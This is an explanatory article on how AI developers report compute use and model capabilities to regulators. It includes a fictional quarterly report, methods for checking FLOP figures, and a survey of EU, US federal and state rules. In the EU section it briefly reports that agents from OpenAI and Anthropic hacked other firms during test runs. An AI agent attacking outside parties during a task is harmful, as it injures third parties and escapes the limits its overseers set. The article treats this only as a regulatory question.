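# Verifiable periodic reporting of AI compute use and capability to regulators

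## What a checkable report must show

Under verifiable periodic reporting of AI compute use and capability, companies that develop or run large AI models regularly report to a government body how much computing power they have, what they use it for and what their models can do. To be verifiable, the figures must be open to checking by someone other than the company. Governments have started on the reporting but have done much less about the checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, found that all three relied on companies' self-reported compute figures and that none had an independent technical way to confirm them.

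The case for such reports starts with what a provider (a company that develops AI models or offers them for use) knows and the regulator does not, such as how the provider used its chips last month and how its newest model performed in tests. Outsiders can make only rough estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.58 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with a 90% interval from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI products, which Google can presumably determine from its own records. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, but Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI still runs from 1.25 to 2.19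 million H100 equivalents.

A provider's internal use of its models is even harder to see. Companies already run models internally, sometimes for a long time before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Users complain about released models and researchers probe them, but purely internal use generates no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. Yet most legal duties begin at release.

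### Why governments ask about compute

"Compute" means computing power. AI chips are processors suited to the arithmetic that AI models need, and large providers run tens of thousands of them together in data centres, mainly for training and inference. Training produces or changes a model. Inference runs the model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. Some inference is internal use, in which the provider's own staff use its models, including unreleased ones, to write code or do research.

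The work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the FLOP a job uses to the distance a car travels. The chip's speed is then measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A large training run today takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

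Compute is easier for regulators to check than data or algorithms, which can be copied onto a disk and leave little trace. It needs buildings, electricity and hardware that few companies can make. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists compute's advantages for verification: frontier models require it, outsiders can detect and measure it, and its supply is concentrated, with TSMC alone producing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

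Compute is also linked to capability, but only loosely. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly. Practical abilities improve too, but with jumps that nobody can reliably predict. Algorithms also improve, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a regulator who saw only training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as the more capable model. A useful report therefore needs test results alongside the compute figures. It also needs figures for inference compute, because a model that uses more compute on each answer can do harder tasks.

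### Four documents that people confuse

The main advantage of a periodic report is that it arrives on a fixed date whether or not anything happened, so the regulator gets a series and can notice a sudden jump or a late filing. An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, and the regulator depends on the provider to recognise the event and disclose it. A public model document, which the industry usually calls a system card or model card, accompanies a release. It leaves out commercial secrets because anyone can read it, and nobody has to write one for a model that stays in-house. In an inspection, the regulator or someone it appoints visits the provider and checks directly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, treats several of these separately. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, providers would publish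 reports on their models, disclose safety incidents and submit to independent audits.

A developer can report the same facts in more than one document, at different levels of detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures for both system cards and private reports to regulators. The public would get summaries, while the regulator would get the sensitive parts, such as hours of chip time, from which a competitor could infer that a new training run is under way.

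### A specimen quarterly report

The table below is a fictional provider's report for the third quarter of 2026, and all its figures are invented. "Chips" means H100-equivalents throughout, so that different chip models are measured on the same scale.

| Line | The provider's entry | Records behind the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips held | 500,000 for the whole quarter: 450,000 on rent from two compute providers, 50,000 of its own | Rental contracts, invoices, equipment lists |
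| 2. Chip-hours by purpose | Final training runs, 88 million; experiments, synthetic data and other research, 420 million; inference for customers, 430 million; internal inference, 80 million; idle time and repairs, 86 million. Total: 1,104 million | Logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips; the compute providers' bills |
| 3. Training runs above 10^25 FLOP | One: model A, 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, on 50,000 chips for 73 days | Training logs, saved copies of the model from during the run |
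| 4. Inference volume | 1.5 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) for customers | Serving logs, customer billing |
| 5. Internal use | 60% of internal inference on unreleased models; tasks: coding, research, evaluation; models typically work for hours without human steering | Access logs, staff policies, samples of sessions |
| 6. Evaluation results | Model A solves 62% of a set of cyber-attack tasks; its predecessor solved 48% | Exact model version, test settings, saved outputs |
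| 7. Changes since the last report | 60,000 more chips than in the second quarter; model A in internal use since 20 September; a correction to last quarter's internal inference, from 41 to 47 million chip-hours | The previous report, a log of corrections |

Lines 1 and 2 must agree. The quarter had 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so 500,000 chips provide 1,104 million chip-hours. The purposes must add up to that total, so idle time needs an entry. The proportions are realistic, since research and training together take 508 million chip-hours and inference takes 510 million, close to the even split that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025. The rental share in line 1 helps with checking because another company holds records of the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

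Line 5 follows Charnock and colleagues, who propose that providers report the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. Providers would also report the models' tasks and how long the models run unsteered. The proposal defines "internally deployed" by task, so a publicly available model counts if staff use it to build the next one. The specimen separates models by release status, which is easier to check but misses public models used this way. Providers may well resist giving their individual figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments build confidential systems for reporting how compute is distributed, and suggests industry-wide totals as one form.

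A score alone in line 6 would be close to useless, because the result depends on which version of the model was tested, what tools it had and how much compute it used. Timing matters too, and Charnock and colleagues suggest fresh scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that some of the standard tests may soon be too easy to separate the best models.

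### Five properties of a good report

Correctness means that what the provider reports is true, which can only be checked if the report defines what it counts. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP while the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator hasn't necessarily lied, because the declared figure leaves out the repeated calculations. But a regulator who compares that figure with an electricity meter will find an unexplained 50% excess.

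Completeness means that the provider has left out nothing the report should contain. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask for declarations that are both correct and complete, and they describe two kinds of omission: undeclared chips and undeclared uses of declared chips. Completeness is harder to test than correctness, because a checker can compare an entry with the records behind it but has no entry to start from when something is omitted.

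If reports are comparable, the regulator can check this quarter's against the last one, and one provider's against another's. Differing definitions currently make this difficult. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute: most estimates cover only the final run of the main training stage, while the EU's AI Act also counts synthetic data and later fine-tuning. Line 2 of the specimen has the same problem. Synthetic data is text that models write for use in training. The specimen's provider enters the compute used to produce it under research, but because producing it is inference, another honest provider might enter it under internal inference. Neither would be wrong, but their internal-use figures would measure different things.

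Quarterly reports are weakest on timeliness. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because providers keep changing their models and the software around them. The invented provider began using model A internally on 20 September. If it files a month after the quarter ends, the regulator learns of this use about 40 days after it began. If the use had begun on 2 July, the delay would have been almost four months.

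Traceability means that each figure leads back to records made at the time, if possible for another purpose. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in a trade journal for accountants, Jim Germer (2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act on this point, arguing that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The AI industry already has some of these records. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), compute providers, the firms that own data centres and rent out computing power, keep billing data and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Those data are probably enough to tell training from inference and to estimate the amount of compute, but they don't show what data went into a model or whether anyone ran a particular evaluation.

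### Correct and still incomplete

On line 3 of the form, the provider must list every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and it lists one, model A. If an inspector recalculates the run's total from the training logs and gets 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the entry is correct.

Suppose the provider also trained a model B in August, disliked the result and abandoned it after 60 million chip-hours. At the same efficiency, that is about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the limit, so model B belongs in line 3. The provider has instead put the hours in line 2 under "experiments, synthetic data and other research", where a failed model arguably also belongs. Every figure in the report is true, and line 2 still adds up to 1,104 million chip-hours.

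The size of the research entry wouldn't reveal model B either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The invented provider's share is 17%, which is within that range and would look ordinary. To find model B, the inspector has to look beyond line 3 and ask what the other 420 million chip-hours were for.

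### Who is filling in the form

How hard the inspector needs to look depends on how model B went missing.

A careless firm may leave a large computing job out of its report because a research team ran it on its own group of chips and nobody told the people who compile the report. Such mistakes don't consistently raise or lower the reported figures, and the firm has no reason to defend them. Clear definitions, a check that the totals add up and a search of the job logs for anything large will catch most of them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and they expect the lower two to catch such errors but to be much less likely to catch fraud.

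A firm can shade its figures without forging anything. It can pick a convenient definition, such as one that counts a model as an experiment, report the better of two test results, and show the inspector genuine records that it has selected. Heim and colleagues think the incentive to obscure results is growing. To limit this selection, the inspector should choose which weeks of logs to open, repeat some evaluations, and compare totals with the compute providers' bills. However, some omissions are harder to catch. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the second, where auditors spend months with internal documents and staff, they expect auditors to spot cherry-picked test results but still miss training runs that the company does not disclose. Finding those runs takes the third level, which requires continuous access and full accounts of compute. In January 2026, the paper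 judged that this level might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

A state that wants to deceive inspectors can train model B in a data centre that appears on no list, order its cloud companies to alter their bills, and frighten employees into silence. Baker and colleagues plan for this kind of state. They divide verification into separate tasks (confirm the declared uses, account for all the time on declared chips, search for hidden chips) and observe that a rational cheat will target the weakest one, so doing the others well hardly helps. Records that the state controls are weak evidence here. The inspector needs measurements from devices that both sides trust, and many of those devices do not exist yet.

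Regulators overseeing companies on their own territory mostly face firms that are careless or shade their figures. These regulators can turn to the courts, and a company doesn't fully control its landlords, suppliers and staff. A company can still commit outright fraud, but how well it can hide the fraud depends on how many of the other records it controls. An AI company that rents nearly all its chips would need its compute providers to lie as well. Google largely supplies its own chips, which is why Heim and colleagues want in-house data centres to count as compute providers too.

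## What providers must report now, and what is proposed

As of December 2026, few laws require AI providers to report regularly. Since January, California has required large developers to submit a summary of certain risks every three months. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027, when Illinois's law also takes effect. Providers must notify the European Union (EU) when a model's training passes a set amount of compute, and the EU can then ask questions. The US Congress has several bills before it but has passed none. The US Commerce Department came closest to requiring regular compute reports, with a 2024 rule that never took effect.

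### The quarterly report that Washington proposed

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to regularly collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require quarterly reports after the survey.

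A company would have had to report if it carried out, or planned to carry out, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same applied if it owned, bought or built, or planned to buy or build, a group of chips with fast connections between them (a cluster) and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s at the precision usual in training. Emails to the Bureau would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and the April email would have had to cover everything the company planned up to 15 October.

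The Bureau would reply to the email with questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. It had 14 days to refile incomplete answers and seven days to explain unclear ones. The questions had to cover the company's training work and the security around it, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangers. The executive order also required the location and total computing power of each large cluster, but the rule's list of question topics included neither. The list was open-ended, so the Bureau could have added them.

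The rule's most useful provision for a checker covers companies with nothing to report. A company that had filed once and then dropped below the limits would have had to confirm, for seven more quarters, that it had no activity above them. During that period, a provider with a hidden cluster would have had to make a false statement every quarter instead of staying silent. A false statement is easier to punish than silence, and it requires somebody at the company to go along with it.

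The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the limits and estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or two weeks' work for one person. This seems low for a company that must answer open-ended questions about its security and testing, but even several times as much work would be a small burden for firms of this size.

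The rule included no routine for checking companies' answers, but the Bureau could in principle have investigated suspicious ones under the Defense Production Act, the rule's legal basis. This 1950 law lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence, and it permits the government to inspect a company's books and premises and take sworn testimony.

The proposed rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final version. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later administration could try again without waiting for Congress.

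### One notice and many questions in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the provider learns that it will. It must also keep technical documentation of the compute, time and energy used in training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for that documentation. The compute figure in it covers only one model's training, and the provider doesn't have to report it every quarter.

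The more regular reporting comes from the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks when they release the model. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. The reports are meant to cover the risks of particular models, not how many chips a provider has or how it uses them.

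The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

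Some of the requests concerned safety: how providers secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how providers monitor them after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October its digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

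It is not entirely clear whether companies had to answer the requests. Rhein-Zeitung and Mondaq both call them binding, but the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and can be fined only for a misleading answer. For models, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documents, which supports the view that the requests were binding. Under either reading, a company that answers falsely risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

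An advantage of this kind of request over a fixed form is that the provider can't arrange its records in advance to suit the questions. But a single set of answers can't show how things change over time. The Act's scope is also disputed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. Because the attacks happened during test runs, the answer may affect how much the EU can learn about what providers do with their models in-house.

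### Three states and a quarterly summary

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. This broadly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state.

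SB 53 requires only one regular filing with the state. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Internal use is the activity outsiders find hardest to see, but the state receives only this summary. A provider could triple its internal inference from one quarter to the next and file much the same summary, as long as its view of the risk hadn't changed. The law doesn't require anyone to compare the summary with the company's records.

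New York copied most of California's requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) also requires the summary every three months, in almost the same words. The laws differ in their administration. In California a developer may set another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York it needs the state's agreement, according to the statutory text on the New York State Senate's page *Reporting*.

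Under guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services, which will run the scheme, each summary is due within 30 days after the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If the first reporting period is the first quarter of 2027, the first summaries will be due by 30 April.

Large developers must also register. The department opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to sign up, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years or whenever something important changes. A new office within the department, called DIGIT, will receive the filings. It will work with a research centre at Binghamton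 University that is to review the companies' safety frameworks and evaluate AI systems independently, which gives New York some capacity to question the filings.

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenues. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include certain misleading statements and failure to file required documents. False information in a disclosure statement carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Over a full year, that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broad enough to cover the quarterly summaries.

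Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, describes its requirements as similar to California's, but with independent audits of safety compliance added. It is therefore the first of the three laws to require routine outside audits.

### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three classes by size, with additional duties for each larger class.

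Every developer covered by the bill would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Under Section 4(d), the report would include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk with their results, and how far third parties took part. Developers would have to provide this information in machine-readable form to make claims about the model easier to verify. The report wouldn't have to include training compute, even though the amount of training compute determines whether the bill applies to a developer.

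The bill would also require large developers to send the Commerce Department, at least every three months, a confidential summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California and New York require a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that made none in a quarter might argue that it has nothing to send. The bill's wording, "an" assessment, is slightly tighter because it seems to presuppose that one exists. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review each summary. Companies would also register yearly, giving their names, offices, owners and contact persons. Licensed outside verifiers at the largest developers would report at least every six months.

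The bill treats false reports unevenly. Section 4(e) forbids developers from knowingly making inaccurate or misleading statements, but only in the transparency reports that accompany a release. False information in the registration carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. For the largest developers, a material misrepresentation in their written response to a verifier's findings could cost up to $1 million a day. No comparable clause covers the quarterly summary, which is the only regular report on internal use and the one the public can't read. General federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material, so a developer that invented a summary would still risk prosecution. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, and a developer could probably submit a vague or selective summary without being prosecuted.

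The bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new obligations of this kind on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, identifies the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill, so far without Obernolte's agreement. Her version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Either version would have to be reintroduced, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers and face a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation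 In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models and to report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would regularly review each company. In the policy framework behind the bill, the rules apply only to companies that develop very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts describes no regular filing by the companies themselves.

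The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model for testing, along with information about its training, before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. Because the requirement applies only to models being released, it would give the government no information about those that developers keep in-house.

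The table compares the five schemes whose reporting duties are the most detailed.

| Scheme and status | Who reports, and to whom | What, and how often | Who checks | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce rule (proposed 2024, never final) | Companies above the training or cluster limit, to Commerce | Quarterly: current and planned training runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Commerce staff, through follow-up questions | None in the rule itself; the Defense Production Act punishes wilful failure to report |
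| EU AI Act and code of practice (Commission powers since August 2026) | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, to the AI Office | One notice per model; risk reports at release and, for signatories' top models, about every six months; incidents; answers on request | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Risk summary on internal use every three months; incidents, usually within 15 days; public reports at release | No routine check of the summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
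| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers, to DIGIT | Risk summary on internal use every three months; incidents, usually within 72 hours; public reports at release; registration every two years | DIGIT, with help from the Binghamton centre | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a false disclosure statement |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill as introduced) | Large developers, to an Under Secretary of Commerce | Risk summary on internal use every three months; incidents, usually within 72 hours; public reports at release; yearly registration | The Under Secretary and outside auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million a day for release reports, $10,000 a day for registration; no specific ban on false quarterly summaries |

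### How much of the specimen report the law would produce

People who follow these laws often claim that current rules mostly require companies to report risk summaries and incidents, and that none requires a regular account of all the compute a company uses. We can test this claim by supposing that every law in force or about to take effect applied to the fictional provider in the specimen report.

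Line 1 (the 500,000 chips), line 2 (the 1,104 million chip-hours) and line 4 (the volume of output for customers) would stay blank. Under the Commerce rule, the government would have learned of any cluster above the limit, but the rule didn't expressly require reports of a cluster's total computing power or the hours used for each purpose.

Line 3 would be partly filled. Model A's training used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the provider would have to notify the Commission. The American states use their 10^26 limit to decide whom the law covers. A company near the limit has to do the calculation, and the National Law Review advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which stays in the company's files. Model B, the failed run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European limit but below the American one. However, the AI Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the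 market, so a provider that abandoned a model could argue that it never owed a notice.

For line 5, California and New York would receive a summary of the risks from internal use, but neither would learn that 60% of internal inference ran on unreleased models unless the provider chose to mention it. Much of line 6 would appear in the public report at release, because that report includes the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments. For line 7, if the scheme had already been running, a New York summary might have included the start of model A's internal use on 20 September by 30 October, but it would not have included the 60,000 extra chips or the corrected chip-hours.

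The second half of the claim is therefore true of all these laws. The first half leaves out the safety frameworks and release reports, which contain most of what companies write under these laws. The EU is also a partial exception, because its officials can obtain a figure for the compute used to train each large model.

Two developments outside AI safety law could narrow the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, another bill in Congress, would require annual environmental impact reports from every AI data centre above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If these reports included electricity use, regulators would have a separate figure to compare with a provider's chip count. But the reports would come from whoever operates the building, often a compute provider with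 many customers. The second development is an interim export-control rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November, aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. Controls on rented chips could eventually give the government another way to obtain compute providers' records.

A regulator may not need a new law to ask for compute totals. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer's disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could add a line for chips held. But the statement is renewed only every two years, which is far too slow for tracking chips. The proposed FRONTIER Act would provide a better way to collect the totals. The largest developers would have to file a response with Commerce after each verifier's report, at least twice a year, and the Under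 Secretary could require additional information in it by regulation. These responses are also among the few documents for which the bill specifically punishes a material omission. If Commerce required them to list chip-hours by purpose, a developer would find it much harder to defend leaving out model B's 60 million.

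## Counting compute and checking a reported figure

Even if a law required providers to report their training compute every quarter, the regulator would receive the provider's own calculation. An inspector can recalculate the figure by hand in two ways, from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it.

### Two formulas for one training run

An AI model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes a token (a word fragment), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. During training, the chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 FLOP more. This gives the first formula:

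*training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. Tokens count every time the model trains on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate compute for the EU AI Act. They give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

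The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The result was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

The second formula needs no knowledge of the model:

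*training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier step. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider trained it on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly an H100), at 40% utilisation, the chips together performed 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Training would then take three million seconds, or about 35 days. The two calculations agree if the records show 10,000 chips busy for 35 days, but if the records show 70 days, the inspector has reason to ask about the difference.

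Utilisation is the weak point in checking a reported compute figure, because the number of chips, their peak speed and the training dates are all fairly easy to confirm. In the specimen report, model A trained on 50,000 chips for 73 days, and its declared 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP implies a utilisation of 35%, which looks normal. But an inspector who knew only the chips and the dates, and accepted any utilisation from 20% to 60%, couldn't rule out any total between 6.3 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

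Asking the provider for its utilisation may not help. Engineers often calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of active parameters, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If the inspector puts that percentage into the second formula, the result is the first formula again, so the two totals will match even if the provider has misstated the number of parameters or tokens. For an independent figure, the inspector needs readings from the chips or a short test run of the same code.

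The two methods often give different estimates even when the provider is honest and has made no mistake. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose makers had published enough detail, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. They propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which would typically lie within about 20% of each.

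The study recommends the hardware formula if regulators want only one method. Its inputs are less sensitive than a model's architecture or the size of its training data, and a compute provider can confirm some of them. The study concedes that comparing the two methods' estimates can't detect fraud, since the model provider supplies the inputs to both.

### Counting inference

Inference has no backward step, so it takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If the model with 100 billion active parameters processes a trillion tokens a day for 90 days, it uses 2 × 10^11 × 9 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Serving customers for that quarter would then take 1.5 times as much compute as training the model did.

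A regulator has to specify which tokens to count. The model processes the tokens a customer sends as well as those it writes, and each takes roughly the same compute. If customers send long documents and the model reads ten tokens for every one it writes, a provider that counts only the written tokens will report one eleventh of the total. Line 4 of the specimen report, "1.5 quadrillion tokens for customers", could mean either the written tokens or the total. Counting every token sent can also overstate the compute used, because providers often store the results for text that customers send repeatedly and so avoid processing it again.

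The inspector can still make a rough check. If the specimen's 1.5 quadrillion tokens include everything processed, and its models average 100 billion active parameters, customers' requests took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The 430 million chip-hours in line 2 could have provided 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at peak speed, so utilisation was about 19%. This is believable because chips generating text one token at a time are idle for much of the time while data is read from memory. A result of 2% or 90% would mean one of the entries is probably wrong.

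Existing laws give providers little reason to do this arithmetic, even though inference can partly replace training. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts.

### One model, several honest totals

Providers can apply both formulas correctly and still report different totals because they count different work. The table lists all the computing behind one invented model, again with 100 billion active parameters. The last column applies the Commission's guidelines for models near or above the 10^25 threshold.

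| Work | FLOP (× 10^24) | Under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 20 trillion tokens | 12 | Count |
| Repeated calculations during that run, to save memory | 4 | Leave out |
| Synthetic data: a larger model with 500 billion active parameters writes 4 trillion tokens, and the provider keeps half | 4 | Count all of it, unless the data are public |
| Reinforcement learning: the model writes 2 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on half of them | 1 | Not named, but the general rule suggests counting it |
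| A training run that the provider abandoned | 3 | Leave out |
| Training the larger model that wrote the synthetic data | 60 | Leave out |

The general rule in the European Commission's guidelines is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, but there are several exceptions. A provider that counted only the main run would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total under the guidelines is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total for all the work is 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

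Repeated calculations are one exception. To work backwards through the model, the chips need the intermediate results from working forwards. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the chips discard many and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating every intermediate result once raises the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8, an increase of one third.

The inspector can use this as a limit on what to accept. In the earlier example of 10^25 FLOP declared and 1.5 × 10^25 executed, recalculating everything once would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10^25, and the operator would have to explain the rest another way. After a crash, the chips repeat the work done since the last saved copy, but this repeated work is usually too small to fill the gap. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures roughly every three hours reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about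 1%.

The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Precision still matters when estimating the total from chip-hours, because a chip typically works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. At the same utilisation, the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run would take about 35 days at 16 bits and about 17 days at 8 bits. An inspector who used the 16-bit peak speed for the 8-bit run would calculate about half the true total. If one chip runs jobs in different number formats and the records don't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

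For synthetic data, the guidelines also count the compute used to generate text that is later discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed them all to find the ten. Public synthetic data doesn't count, since a provider may be unable to tell it from anything else on the internet. This gives providers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. Publishing the synthetic data in the table could lower the provider's total from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would have left out all reusable synthetic data, arguing that it resembles text written by people, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists it among the things to count.

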